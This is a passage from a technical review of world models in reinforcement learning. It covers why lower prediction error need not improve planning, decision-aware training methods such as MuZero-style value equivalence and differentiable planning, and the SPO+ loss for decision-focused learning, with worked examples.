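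A model can also predict recorded behaviour well without learning what the actions do. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between predicting what usually happens next and predicting what would happen if someone chose a particular action. For example, if the drivers in a set of recordings always brake at red lights, a model could accurately predict from the red light alone that the car will slow down, while ignoring the pedals. But a planner that used this model to test accelerating at a red light would wrongly find that the car slows down anyway.

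Finally, a model can make it harder to search for good actions. Lambert and colleagues note that neural networks can introduce bumps that the real system does not have. The planner may then miss the best sequence of actions, even if the model would rank it first.

### Prediction error and planning in a latent world model

Many newer world models compress each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding or latent state, and predict the next embedding rather than the next observation itself. In *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, Cheung and He (2026) tested whether lower prediction error improves planning in a 15-million-parameter model of this kind.

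The size of an error in an embedding has no fixed meaning, because each model learns its own scale. Cheung and He therefore trained a decoder to convert embeddings of real images into physical quantities such as positions and angles. They then froze the decoder, applied it to the predicted embeddings and compared the results with the simulator's true state.

The main test used PushT, a task in which a planner moves a block on a flat surface. The researchers trained an existing model for five more epochs, once with each of three random seeds. At each checkpoint, they ran the planner on the same 50 test cases with three planning seeds. The table shows averages over the three training runs. The last column covers cases where the block started in a region with little training data.

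| Extra epochs | Change in prediction error | Planning success | Success with sparse data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 90.0% | 80.0% |
| 1 | −32.0% | 94.4% | 89.2% |
| 2 | −36.8% | 93.6% | 85.8% |
| 3 | −37.9% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| 4 | −39.3% | 94.7% | 88.3% |
| 5 | −39.7% | 94.7% | 87.5% |

The first epoch lowered prediction error and raised planning success by 4.4 percentage points. After that, prediction error kept falling in every run, but success hardly changed. Across the fifteen checkpoints from epochs 1 to 5, the correlation between prediction error and success was −0.010. If prediction error were a useful proxy, the correlation would be clearly negative, because success would rise as error fell. Including the starting model makes the correlation −0.88, but Cheung and He do not rely on this because the first epoch accounts for nearly all of it.

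The correlation of −0.010 is an imprecise estimate. Even if the fifteen points were independent, the usual 95% interval would run from about −0.52 to 0.50, so the proxy could still be moderately useful. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each run supplied five successive checkpoints of the same model and the points are therefore not independent.

An effect would also have been hard to detect in the later epochs. The first epoch removed 32% of the original error, while the next four removed another 7.7%. If success had kept rising at the same rate relative to the error removed, it would have gained about 1.1 points (4.4 × 7.7/32). The actual gain was 0.2 points, but the three runs changed by +2.0, 0 and −1.3 points, a spread too wide to distinguish 0.2 from 1.1. The data are therefore consistent both with Cheung and He's conclusion that the relationship stopped after the first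 epoch and with a relationship that continued at the same rate.

Cheung and He considered whether planning had reached its ceiling. Success in the cases with sparse data started at 80%, which left room for improvement, but it did not increase after the first epoch either, so a ceiling is less likely to be the full explanation. However, the fall from 89.2% to 87.5% is a difference of two cases out of 120, so these results cannot settle the question.

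The stronger evidence comes from TwoRoom, where the planner must navigate through a doorway. Continued training cut prediction error by 93%, but planning success changed by −0.7 points (95% interval −4.2 to +3.1). The original model succeeded in 82% to 88% of cases, depending on the planning seed, so there was room for a much larger gain. The interval is approximate because there were only three training runs, but a benefit of more than a few points looks unlikely. In PushT, by contrast, a 40% cut in prediction error came with a gain of 4.9 points in planning success, and the interval excluded zero.

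Results from single evaluations would have been hard to interpret. In a third task, moving a cube, the unmodified model's success rate ranged from 58% to 84% across evaluation seeds. This 26-point spread is over five times the largest effect of training in any of the three tasks. In PushT, the unmodified model's success rate ranged from 84% to 96%.

Cheung and He did not test why planning failed to improve. They suggest that the prediction error may mostly come from transitions that planning never visits, that errors may build up over many steps, or that the planner may be the limiting factor. They did increase the share of training data drawn from sparse regions, from 27% to 44%. Planning success in those regions rose by 1.2 points, with an interval from −3.6 to +6.0. This gives little support to the idea that a shortage of relevant data was the problem, though the interval is wide.

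### A planner that collapses as its model improves

In the latent world model, extra accuracy at worst had no effect on control. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) report a case in which control became much worse. Their task was LunarLander, in which a simulated craft must land gently on a pad. They trained a recurrent world model, which carries a memory from one step to the next, on 872 landings and crashes by human pilots. They saved 100 checkpoints over 500 epochs and ran a planner with each one for 20 episodes.

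In the first run the researchers analysed, the average return climbed to +153 at about epoch 310 and collapsed after epoch 380, while the validation loss kept improving throughout. Five of eight later runs, with different random seeds, also collapsed. Among five runs that the researchers compared directly, the one with the worst validation loss late in training had by far the best return, +189.

In some runs, however, the return rose steadily as the loss fell. The outcome could even depend on the hardware. With the same seed and settings, training collapsed on one type of graphics card, ending with a return of −32, but did not collapse on another, where it ended at +158. None of the eight runs collapsed when the researchers used the same kind of model for Reacher, a different control task.

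In earlier versions of the paper, Smolyanskiy and Shock claimed that they could choose good checkpoints without running the planner. They measured how much the model's reward prediction depends on parts of its internal state that later observations can reveal. In the first run, this measure had a rank correlation of −0.71 with the planner's return. They withdrew the claim after the correlation ranged from −0.71 to +0.79 in further runs, which meant that a low value went with high returns in some runs and low returns in others.

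They then looked for a replacement among 27 offline measures, which use only the model and recorded data. Summarising each measure in four ways gave 108 candidates, which they compared with the outcomes of 17 runs. The best candidate had a correlation of 0.82 in absolute value, but with so many candidates and so few runs, a correlation this large can easily arise by chance. In 12 new runs, the same candidate had correlations of only −0.17 and −0.09 with the two outcomes they tested.

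The researchers also tested whether model exploitation could explain the collapse. If the planner were increasingly finding plans that led to unfamiliar states, the imagined states should have moved further from the training data, but their distance stayed almost constant in all nine runs tested. The planner's predicted advantage over the human pilots' actions was also about the same in healthy and collapsing runs. These tests were incomplete. The first covered only flight before the craft touched the ground, so it could have missed errors during landing. Model exploitation remains a possible explanation, but it has no direct support in this case.

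One serious error did appear in every run tested. A crash costs 100 points of reward, and the model predicted about −80 when it was given the observation of the crash, but only −7 to −10 when it had to predict the same crash 25 steps ahead. Crashes are rare in the data, so this error has little effect on the average loss, but it has a large effect on planning a landing. Healthy runs had the same error, so it cannot by itself explain why other runs collapsed.

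### Agents that learn to predict the next observation

Developers also use prediction to train language-model agents, which act by writing commands and reading the results. These agents may not have a separate planner. The same network learns to predict the next observation and later chooses the actions, and developers hope that learning to predict will help it choose better actions.

Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* by giving some agents the wrong answers. They used a 7-billion-parameter language model and ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. In one condition, the model earned a reward when its prediction resembled the true next observation. In another, they replaced the true observation with a real one from an unrelated moment. In a third, a coin flip decided the reward.

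The table shows the accuracy of the agents' predictions and their success rate on a single attempt. The researchers tested the agents with and without a list of the actions possible at each step.

| Reward during training | Prediction accuracy | Success with action list | Success without list |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 45.8% | 11.5% | 0.02% |
| True next observation | 57.0% | 37.3% | 9.0% |
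| Unrelated observation | 27.3% | 34.6% | 14.5% |
| Coin flip | 52.8% | 30.4% | 14.3% |

Training agents on unrelated observations cut their prediction accuracy to well below its starting level, but still tripled their success rate when they had an action list. Agents trained on true observations had a success rate 2.7 points higher than that with the list, but did worse than the other group without it. They wrote commands that the environment could not carry out on 65% of their steps, compared with 50% for the agents trained on unrelated observations.

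Most of the benefit must therefore have come from something other than learning correct facts about the environment. All the trained agents considered alternative actions more often and spent less time repeating themselves. With the action list, the share of steps spent in loops fell from 25% to about 2% after coin-flip training. A developer who compared only the first two rows of the table would have seen prediction and success improve together, and might have concluded that better prediction caused the higher success.

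The finding that true observations can make an agent worse is less secure. When Che and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate a better-informed copy of itself, success without the list was almost the same for true observations (4.8%) and unrelated ones (4.9%). In a second environment, ScienceWorld, the agents trained on true observations had the highest success rate on a single attempt, although all the rates were below 2%. With 64 attempts, these agents solved fewer tasks than those trained on unrelated observations or coin flips. The confidence intervals for success rates come from resampling the tasks, so they do not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

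### Simulated people and generated video

A world model can also include people. Robots need a lot of practice with human partners, but practice with real people is slow and costly, so developers often use simulated ones. They usually judge these simulations by how closely they match recordings of human behaviour. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) asked whether the most realistic simulations also make the best training partners.

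They built eight models of motorway drivers and six models of a person handing over an object. They trained a separate robot policy with each model, using three random seeds, and tested every policy against newly fitted versions of all the models for that task. They then checked which model each realism measure would have selected as the training partner. Regret was 0 if that model had produced the best policy and 1 if it had produced the worst.

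No measure worked reliably for both tasks. The Fréchet distance, a common measure of how much two sets of samples differ, had a regret of 1 in every version of the handover test. For driving, its regret ranged from 0 to 0.85 depending on how the researchers represented the vehicles' paths. An average over hand-chosen features such as speed and acceleration had a regret of 0 for driving and 1 for handovers. A developer could have found out which measure to trust only by training and testing the policies, which would have made the measure unnecessary.

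The final score averages over all the simulated partners, including driving models that crash in roughly half of their runs and two that accelerate at random. A policy can therefore score well by coping with unrealistic drivers, which partly explains why realism was a poor guide to the score. The researchers did not test any of the policies with real people.

Another of their results avoids the first of these problems because it uses only the tests against IDM, a realistic driver model. In those tests, the policy trained with IDM earned an average reward of 26.9, but policies trained with five other models all did better. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training with more difficult drivers may teach a policy to handle situations it would otherwise rarely meet. Difficulty alone was not enough, however, since the two random driver models crashed most often and produced poor policies.

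The same question now arises for models that generate video of what a robot or vehicle will see next. Their developers often report how realistic the video looks or how closely it matches a recording. In an open-loop test, the model predicts from recorded observations, whereas in a closed-loop test, a policy acts on the generated observations and the model continues from its own output. Yu and colleagues write that many world models "look strong open-loop and degrade sharply closed-loop". This is a general judgement in a position paper, so it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the two tests on the same models. It fits the mechanisms described above, though, because errors can build up in a closed loop and a policy can take actions that are rare in the recordings. Yu and colleagues do not object to judging video by its appearance if the purpose is to make video.

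### Where prediction-based training succeeds

Despite these results, agents can still learn control by learning to predict. Dreamer, a well-known family of model-based agents, trains a recurrent world model largely by prediction, then trains a policy on imagined experience generated by that model. Smolyanskiy and Shock used the same approach in LunarLander, alongside the planner that sometimes collapsed.

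The best policy trained in imagination averaged a return of +189.5 over 100 new episodes. A policy trained by direct practice in the simulator scored +183.7, so the two performed about equally well on average. The first policy used 180,916 steps of recorded data, while the second used 11.8 million steps, about 65 times as many. The policy trained in imagination landed well more often, but it had five disastrous episodes out of 100, compared with one for the other policy.

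The saving in data is smaller if it includes the data used to choose a world model. The researchers found the most dependable checkpoints by running the planner for 20 episodes with each of the 100 checkpoints. At a maximum of 600 steps per episode, this could have added as many as 1.2 million steps. Even with all of those steps included, the policy trained in imagination would still have needed between 8 and 9 times less data than the other policy.

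The human recordings were also useful without a world model. A simple policy that copied the pilots' successful landings landed well when it sampled actions from its predicted probabilities, with an average return of +185.6 over 20 episodes. When the same network always took the most likely action, the average return fell to −190.2, although its prediction score was unchanged. The pilots had fired the main engine in short bursts, and always taking the most likely action turned a 55% chance of firing into continuous firing.

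Dreamer-type training may succeed partly because its loss already includes part of the target. The world model in LunarLander learned to predict rewards and the end of an episode as well as observations, while the models in the 2020 study learned to predict only the next state.

Prediction-based training can also work well until a task needs no further accuracy. In one cartpole experiment by Lambert and colleagues, the controller reached the maximum reward of 180 long before log-likelihood stopped improving, and the extra accuracy did not reduce the reward. When the researchers gave the same models a new goal, moving the cart to a different position, the controller did well near the original position and worse in areas with little training data. More accurate predictions in those areas could have helped with the new goal, even though the original task did not need them.

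Che and colleagues cite a controlled study that offers some evidence of a similar benefit with Rubik's cubes. Training a model to predict the cube's state made its internal record of that state more accurate, and models with more accurate records gained more from later training on the task itself. Every later state of a cube follows exactly from its current state and the moves, so almost any error in the record can spoil a solution. Household tasks are more forgiving because an agent can try an action, see that it failed and choose another.

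## Can a world model be trained for the decisions it will serve?

Log-likelihood doesn't depend on how a planner will use the predictions. One remedy is decision-aware training, in which the model's loss reflects that use. Wei and colleagues surveyed 46 papers that propose ways to do this and sorted them into four families.

| Family | What it changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution correction | The weight of each transition in the model's loss, and sometimes the policy's loss | AMPL |
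| Control as inference | Both losses, which come from one shared objective | MNM |
| Value equivalence | The model's loss, which measures errors in value instead of errors in the next state | MuZero |
| Differentiable planning | The model's loss, which includes the planner's own calculation | OMD |

### Giving more weight to relevant data

Lambert and colleagues tried a simple version in their 2020 study. They kept the usual prediction loss for cartpole but multiplied each transition's loss by c × e^(−d), where d is the transition's distance from an expert trajectory and c is a constant. Weighting of this kind can help in the example of the cart on carpet and ice. If each push on ice gets 1% of the weight of a push on carpet, the best value of b falls from 2.8 to about 1.17, and a planner trying to move the cart one metre on carpet moves it 86 centimetres instead of 36.

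To test the method, the researchers sampled 25 million transitions from across cartpole's states and actions and measured how far each was from the 200 points of an expert run. They then trained models on sets of 10 to 2,500 transitions, varying how far the transitions could be from the expert run. Weighting improved the average reward for small training sets but made the results more variable for large ones. The controller also did worse when all the data lay very close to the expert run, because its actions are partly random and the model was unreliable after small departures from that run.

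The main drawback is that the method needs a near-optimal trajectory in advance, and a developer who has one has already solved much of the problem. Distribution correction avoids this by using the current policy as the reference. It gives each recorded state and action the weight

w(s, a) = (how often the current policy reaches it) / (how often it occurs in the data)

In the cart example, 10% of the data came from carpet. For a policy that pushes the cart only on carpet, each carpet push gets a weight of 1/0.1 = 10 and each ice push gets a weight of zero, so the best value of b is exactly 1.

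AMPL applies this idea to learning from a fixed set of recordings. It repeats three steps:

1. Estimate w for every recorded state and action.
2. Train the model to maximise the log-likelihood of the recorded transitions, each multiplied by its weight.
3. Train the policy inside the model to maximise the reward plus a bonus for staying close to the recorded behaviour.

The bonus in step 3 limits how far the policy departs from the data, one of the two sources of error in the simulation lemma. According to Wei and colleagues, AMPL outperformed several leading methods on most of the datasets in a standard benchmark, and the weights were crucial to this result. A related method, TOM, uses similar weights while the agent is still collecting data. In simulated robot tasks, it learned from fewer samples and reached higher returns than MBPO, a widely used method that trains its model by ordinary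 likelihood.

Weighting cannot supply information about states that never appear in the recordings. The true ratio is also unknown, so it has to be estimated, and errors in the estimate affect the model.

Some researchers instead change the prediction task without considering decisions. In *Gibbs Variational Last Layers for Long-Horizon Dynamics Learning*, Brunzema, Hose and Trimpe (2026) trained models on stretches of a trajectory instead of isolated steps, which improved long-range predictions across 18 dynamical systems. This training addresses the build-up of errors over a plan, but long-range accuracy is still a proxy for good control.

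### One objective for the model and the policy

Control as inference treats success as an event with a probability, and trains the model and the policy together to make success likely. The algorithm MNM, from the paper *Mismatched No More*, does this with a lower bound on the expected return. For a single step with a positive reward R, and leaving out a term for the choice of action, the bound is

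log E_true[R] ≥ E_model[log R + log(p_true / p_model)]

The left side is the logarithm of the real expected reward, which is the target. The right side is the average log reward in imagined outcomes, minus a penalty for making outcomes more likely in the model than they are in reality. The right side can never exceed the left, so a high value guarantees a high real expected reward. An earlier algorithm, VMBPO, also used one objective for both parts, but that objective was an upper bound, so it could rise without any improvement in the real return.

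MNM generates imagined experience with the current model and policy. It then trains a classifier to distinguish real transitions from imagined ones, which gives an estimate of log(p_true / p_model). It updates both the model and the policy to raise the same score.

The best model for this objective can be inaccurate. Suppose a risky action earns 10 with probability 0.2 and 1 otherwise, for an average of 2.8, while a safe action always earns 2. With an accurate model, the risky action scores 0.2 × ln 10 = 0.46 and the safe one scores ln 2 = 0.69. The policy would choose the safe action, because taking logarithms shrinks large rewards. The model that maximises the score instead predicts a reward of 10 with probability 0.71 for the risky action. After the penalty, that action scores ln 2.8 = 1.03, so the policy correctly chooses it for its higher average reward.

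Wei and colleagues report the same kind of optimism in practice, with goals appearing closer in a trained MNM agent's imagined runs than they really were. In simulated robot tasks with rare rewards, such as opening a door, MNM often beat MBPO by a large margin. It also beat SAC, a standard method that learns without a world model.

In *Optimistic World Models*, Mete, Sheikh and colleagues (2026) added a milder form of optimism to DreamerV3, a recent version of Dreamer. They kept the ordinary prediction loss and added a term, with a weight of only 0.0001, that makes imagined transitions more likely when they lead to better results than expected. They mainly wanted to encourage exploration, but they note that the term also balances accuracy against reward.

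They tested the agent on 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play per game. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%, the mean rose from 97% to 153%. However, two games account for about 97% of this gain:

| Game | Mean score, DreamerV3 | Mean score, optimistic version | Median, DreamerV3 | Median, optimistic version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krull | 8,320 | 16,816 | 8,955 | 7,215 |
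| Up N Down | 24,954 | 91,717 | 14,185 | 51,325 |

In Krull, the mean doubled while the median fell, so a few exceptionally high scores must have produced the increase. The gain in Up N Down is more convincing because the median rose too. Across all 26 games, the mean score rose in 14, fell in 11 and stayed at zero in one. Adding the same term to STORM, another agent with a world model, raised its overall mean from 76% to 81%. These results are stronger evidence of large gains in particular games than of a general improvement. The amount of optimism also matters. In a cartpole task with rare rewards, a weight of 0.1 gave poor results.

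Optimism is riskier when an agent learns only from recorded data, because it cannot try an action and find out that the model was wrong. RAMBO, which Wei and colleagues place in the value-equivalence family, therefore makes the model pessimistic. It trains the model both to predict the recorded transitions and to lower the value of the states the policy reaches in simulation. A plan can then keep a high predicted return only where the data support it. RAMBO had the best overall results among the methods compared on four simulated robot tasks.

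### Predicting value instead of the next state

The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state onwards. An agent that uses its model only to estimate returns needs the right average value for the next state, even if the model gets the state itself wrong. Farahmand, Barreto and Nikovski (2017), in *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore argued that a log-likelihood loss asks for more than the decision requires. Their value-aware approach measures the error in value. In its simplest form, the loss for a state and action is

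(E_model[V(s′)] − E_true[V(s′)])²

where s′ is the next state. This table compares it with KL divergence in two cases. In each case, the action leads to one of two states.

| Values of the two states | True probabilities | Model's probabilities | KL divergence (nats) | Error in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 1.76 | 0 |
| 5 and −100 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 0.025 | 4.2 |

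A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithms are natural. In the first case, the model swaps the two probabilities, which is a large prediction error, but the expected value is 5 either way, so the value-aware loss is zero. In the second case, one state is worth −100, and the model overestimates its probability. The true expected value is 0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 100 = 3.95, while the model's estimate is 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.25. If another action has a guaranteed value of 2, an agent using this model will choose it and lose 1.95. Measured by log-likelihood, the first error is about 70 times worse than the second, although only the second affects the decision.

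The true value function is unknown during training. The 2017 version of the loss therefore uses whichever candidate value function makes the model's error largest. This protects against a bad guess but makes the loss hard to minimise. A later version, iterative value-aware model learning, instead uses the agent's latest estimate of the value function. For each recorded transition, it compares the average estimated value of the model's predicted next states with the estimated value of the real next state, then adjusts the model to reduce the squared difference.

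*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a general definition. It uses the Bellman update, which estimates a state's value by adding the expected immediate reward to γ times the expected value of the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a given set of policies and set of value functions if they produce the same Bellman update for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets.

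The choice of sets determines how much of the environment the model must represent. If the only value function is (5, 5), any probabilities for the two states give the correct expected value. Adding a second function, (5, 0), makes the expected value five times the probability of the first state, so the model must give that state its true probability of 0.9. As the sets grow, fewer models meet the requirement, until only the true model does.

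Grimm and colleagues argue that an agent with limited capacity should use that capacity for whatever matters for planning. They compared their loss with ordinary likelihood in two small grid-like tasks and in cartpole. When they restricted the model's complexity, their loss led to much better performance than likelihood did, and performance improved further as they added value functions to the set.

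### What MuZero's model learns

MuZero, a game-playing agent published in 2020, is the best-known large-scale example of value equivalence. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, planned with the true rules of the game, but MuZero learns its own model instead. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) explains that this model is never trained to reproduce the next observation.

MuZero first encodes the current observation as a latent state. For each action it considers, a dynamics network predicts the reward and the next latent state. Another network predicts the value of each latent state and the probability of choosing each action there. These probabilities, called the policy prior, guide a tree search toward actions that look promising.

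For training, MuZero takes a recorded sequence of actions and runs the model through the same actions. At each step, it compares three predictions with their targets:

- The reward should match the real reward.
- The value should match the real rewards over the next few steps plus an estimate of what follows.
- The action probabilities should match how often the tree search tried each action.

With this loss, MuZero matched AlphaZero's superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi, and set a new record on Atari games. A model can therefore support excellent decisions without being trained to predict what the agent will see. But this success does not show that the model is value equivalent to the real game, because the value network and the policy prior also contribute to MuZero's choices.

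He and colleagues examined the model separately. They trained 30 agents each for cartpole and a deterministic version of LunarLander, and 20 for the Atari game Breakout. The model predicted the rewards of MuZero's own policy almost perfectly over short horizons, but its errors grew over 5 to 10 steps and were also larger for action sequences that the policy was unlikely to choose. In cartpole and LunarLander, models from early in training were especially poor at evaluating the better policies that the same agents learned later. An agent with such a model may fail to recognise a better policy even if its search finds one.

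The researchers then replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities for all actions, and the value network's estimates with random play inside the model, so the search depended on the model alone. In cartpole the search still worked to some extent, though much less well than with the true dynamics. In LunarLander and Breakout it failed completely.

Restoring the policy prior helped in cartpole and LunarLander, where search with the learned model could then outperform the prior alone, though the gain was small compared with what the true dynamics allowed. In Breakout, search still could not beat the prior. He and colleagues found that the prior keeps the search close to familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. MuZero's training therefore reduces the mismatch for the current policy without producing a model that is reliable for every policy. They speculate that the model may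 help mainly by giving the agent a better representation of values and policies.

### Training through the planner

Differentiable planning includes the planner's calculation in the model's loss. In the cart-on-carpet example, to move the cart one metre, the planner chooses the strength u that satisfies b × u = 1. The cart actually moves u metres, so the loss for the decision is (u − 1)².

At b = 2.8, the planner chooses u = 0.357. If b increases slightly, u must decrease at a rate of −u/b = −0.128 to keep b × u equal to 1. The loss changes with u at a rate of 2(u − 1) = −1.29. Multiplying the two rates gives 0.16, so raising b would raise the loss. Gradient descent therefore lowers b until it reaches 1, without using the recordings on ice. This technique is called implicit differentiation because it uses the condition that the planner's answer must satisfy, without tracing each step of the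 planner's search.

An algorithm called Optimal Model Design (OMD) does the same for tasks with many steps. It uses Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards:

1. Find the Q function that is optimal inside the current model.
2. Take real transitions and measure the squared difference between Q(s, a) and r + γV(s′), where V(s′) is the value that the same Q function gives to the real next state.
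3. Use implicit differentiation to find how a change in the model would change Q, and therefore this error.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the error.

The model affects the loss only through the Q function it produces, so it has no separate prediction target. Wei and colleagues describe this family of algorithms as the most direct approach to objective mismatch. Another algorithm in the family, DCEM, matched Dreamer on two simulated tasks with roughly a tenth of the data.

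Differentiable planning is complex and computationally demanding because every change to the model also changes the solution to the planning problem. In 2020, Lambert and colleagues wrote that methods connecting the reward directly to the controller solve the mismatch in theory but had proved hard to scale to complex systems. OMD and DCEM appeared around that time or later, but the survey still describes the use of differentiable planning in reinforcement learning as limited.

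### When decision-aware training helps most

In the survey's comparisons, training a model for the decisions it will serve helps most clearly when the model is too small for its environment or receives irrelevant information. OMD beat likelihood training in cartpole and one simulated robot task when the researchers restricted the network or added distracting inputs. PAML, which trains a model to give the right gradient for improving the policy, did substantially better than likelihood training in a simple control problem with irrelevant inputs. Without those inputs, PAML learned more slowly than likelihood training and ended with worse results. In more complex robot simulations, the two methods performed about equally well with or without those inputs.

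This pattern fits the theory, since the choice of loss matters most when a model is too limited to avoid errors. A decision-aware loss can then focus the model's capacity on reducing the errors that affect decisions.

Larger systems also do well with losses that include values, but their results are harder to attribute to the loss. TD-MPC trains its model to predict value, reward and the next latent state. With the same hyperparameters on all 104 control tasks, it substantially outperformed earlier methods, including DreamerV3. However, TD-MPC chooses actions by planning with its model, while DreamerV3 uses a policy trained on trajectories simulated by its model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

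### Wrong value estimates

A value-aware loss depends on the accuracy of its value function, which is usually poor early in training. Suppose an agent has never encountered the trap in the earlier example and estimates that both next states are worth 5. The loss is then zero whatever probability the model gives to the trap, so training does not correct that probability. The model may also predict states unlike any in the agent's data. The value estimates for these states can be very wrong, which makes the loss wrong too.

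*Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* addresses this problem with a method called VaGraM, which evaluates the value function only near real next states. VaGraM measures how steeply the estimated value changes with each part of the state, then multiplies the squared prediction error for that part by the square of the slope. For example, if value changes by 3 per metre of height and does not depend on colour, an error of 0.1 metres in height adds (3 × 0.1)² = 0.09 to the loss, while an error in colour adds nothing.

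Wei and colleagues report that this made the loss stable in two simulated robot tasks, even when early value estimates were inaccurate. VaGraM and likelihood training reached similar solutions with large networks, but VaGraM did better when the network had fewer layers or the inputs included distractions.

Many recent systems handle weak value estimates by adding an ordinary prediction loss to value-aware training, usually for the next latent state. The model can then learn something useful before the agent has good value estimates. *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents made no real progress on simulated humanoid tasks without such a loss.

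### Bias from random predictions

Value-aware losses can also favour the wrong model even when the value function is correct and the data are unlimited. Voelcker and colleagues traced this problem to models that make random predictions. In practice, an agent often draws one next state from the model and compares its value with the value of the real next state. The average of this squared difference is

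(error in expected value)² + variance of the model's predicted values + a constant

The constant depends only on the environment. The variance term rewards a model for making less random predictions, whether or not they are more accurate.

In the trap example, the correct model gives the trap a probability of 0.01. Its expected value is exactly right, but its predicted values have a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 × 105² = 109. A model that ignores the trap has an error of 5 − 3.95 = 1.05 and no variance, so its loss is only 1.05² = 1.1, apart from the constant. Training would therefore choose the model that ignores the trap.

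Voelcker and colleagues correct the loss by drawing at least two predictions from the model, estimating the variance and subtracting it. In 1,000 small, randomly generated problems, the corrected loss reliably gave the lowest error in predicted value unless the environment was almost deterministic.

A random environment does not by itself cause this bias. Voelcker and colleagues prove that, under certain continuity conditions, a deterministic model, which has no variance term, can predict the correct expected value one step ahead in a random environment. In the trap example, if value changes smoothly between −100 and 5 across a connected space of states, some state must be worth exactly 3.95. A deterministic model can predict that state every time, even if the real system never reaches it. The proof shows that a suitable model exists, but training may still fail to find it.

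MuZero's loss can cause a further problem with random models, because it trains the value function as well as the model. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the next state is worth 0 or 10. Even a perfect model draws its prediction independently of the real outcome, so the loss will often compare a predicted state worth 0 with a real state worth 10. On average, this pushes the estimated value of both states towards 5. Subtracting the variance does not guarantee the right value for each state. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the model with the corrected loss and learning the values separately with a standard method.

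They tested the correction on seven difficult tasks with simulated humanoids and dogs. It clearly improved the MuZero-style loss on the humanoid tasks but made less difference on the dog tasks. A deterministic model did best on the humanoid tasks, but random models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator itself is deterministic. Developers therefore cannot assume that using a deterministic model is the best way to avoid the bias.

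### New rewards and new policies

A model trained for one task may leave out information that another task needs. In the first row of the value table, the model swapped the probabilities of two states that were both worth 5. Suppose a new goal makes the first state worth 5 and the second worth 0. The true expected value is then 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, but the model's estimate is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A model trained by likelihood could have served both goals without retraining.

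Changing the policy can cause a similar problem even if the reward stays the same, as He and colleagues found when they used MuZero's early models to evaluate its later policies. Most decision-aware methods limit this problem by updating the model and the policy in small, alternating steps, which works only while the agent can keep collecting data.

These models are also harder to inspect. An engineer can check an ordinary world model by comparing its predictions with what happened, but a value-equivalent model may differ from reality in ways that do no harm. Wei and colleagues warn that correcting only some of such a model's predictions could make its values wrong.

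Training on many tasks may reduce the problem, because each new reward adds another value function that the model must get right. TD-MPC offers some support for this. After training on 80 tasks, it performed almost twice as well when fine-tuned on new tasks as it did when trained from scratch. But the researchers did not examine its model's accuracy, so the improvement could also have come from better representations or a better starting policy.

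## When does training on the target beat training on a proxy?

In control, each action changes what happens next, so the harm from one bad prediction is hard to isolate. In many other problems, a prediction informs a single decision. For example, a delivery company predicts travel times and then plans the day's routes. Once the company knows the true times, it can calculate the decision regret of every past prediction. Its developers could therefore train the model to reduce regret directly, which is called decision-focused learning. The usual alternative is to train the model to predict accurately first, often by minimising squared error, and then optimise the decision as if the predictions were correct.

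### Why regret is hard to optimise

In the two-route example, the choice depends only on the predicted gap, which is the predicted time for route 2 minus that for route 1. The true gap is one minute. Regret is one minute when the predicted gap is negative and jumps to zero when the gap becomes positive. Model A predicts a gap of −0.1. Changing this to −0.09 leaves the regret at one minute, so regret, like the error rate, has no useful slope. The cart example was easier because the strength of the push changed smoothly with the model's parameter.

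The survey *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) explains why larger problems behave the same way. In a linear program, where costs and constraints are linear, at least one best solution always lies at a corner of the set of allowed decisions. The set has a finite number of corners, so a small change in the predictions usually leaves the solution at the same corner.

One remedy is to add random noise to the predictions and average the regret. If the noise in the predicted gap has a standard deviation of one minute, a commuter using model A takes route 1 about 46% of the time, for an average regret of 0.54 minutes. Raising the model's predicted gap to zero would lower the average to 0.50, so the loss now has a slope. But this averaged regret differs from the regret of the commuter's actual decision.

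### The SPO+ loss

Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, instead replaced regret with a convex upper bound, which they called the SPO+ loss. Let c(w) be the true time for route w and ĉ(w) the predicted time. Let ŵ be the route with the shortest predicted time and w* the route with the shortest true time. The regret is c(ŵ) − c(w*), and for any number α it equals

[c(ŵ) − αĉ(ŵ)] + αĉ(ŵ) − c(w*)

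The derivation then takes three steps, none of which can make the result smaller than the regret:

1. Replace the part in square brackets with its largest value over all routes. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that this still gives the exact regret if α is chosen well for each example.
2. Set α to 2 for every example.
3. Replace the remaining ĉ(ŵ) with ĉ(w*), which is at least as large because ŵ has the shortest predicted time. This step makes the loss convex in the predictions.

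The result is

SPO+ = max over w of [c(w) − 2ĉ(w)] + 2ĉ(w*) − c(w*)

For model A, the values in brackets are 10 − 2 × 10.6 = −11.2 and 11 − 2 × 10.5 = −10, so the loss is −10 + 21.2 − 10 = 1.2. For model B, they are 10 − 2 × 5 = 0 and 11 − 2 × 20 = −29, so the loss is 0 + 10 − 10 = 0.

| | Predicted gap | Squared error | Regret | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −0.1 | 0.61 | 1 | 1.2 |
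| Model B | 15 | 106 | 0 | 0 |
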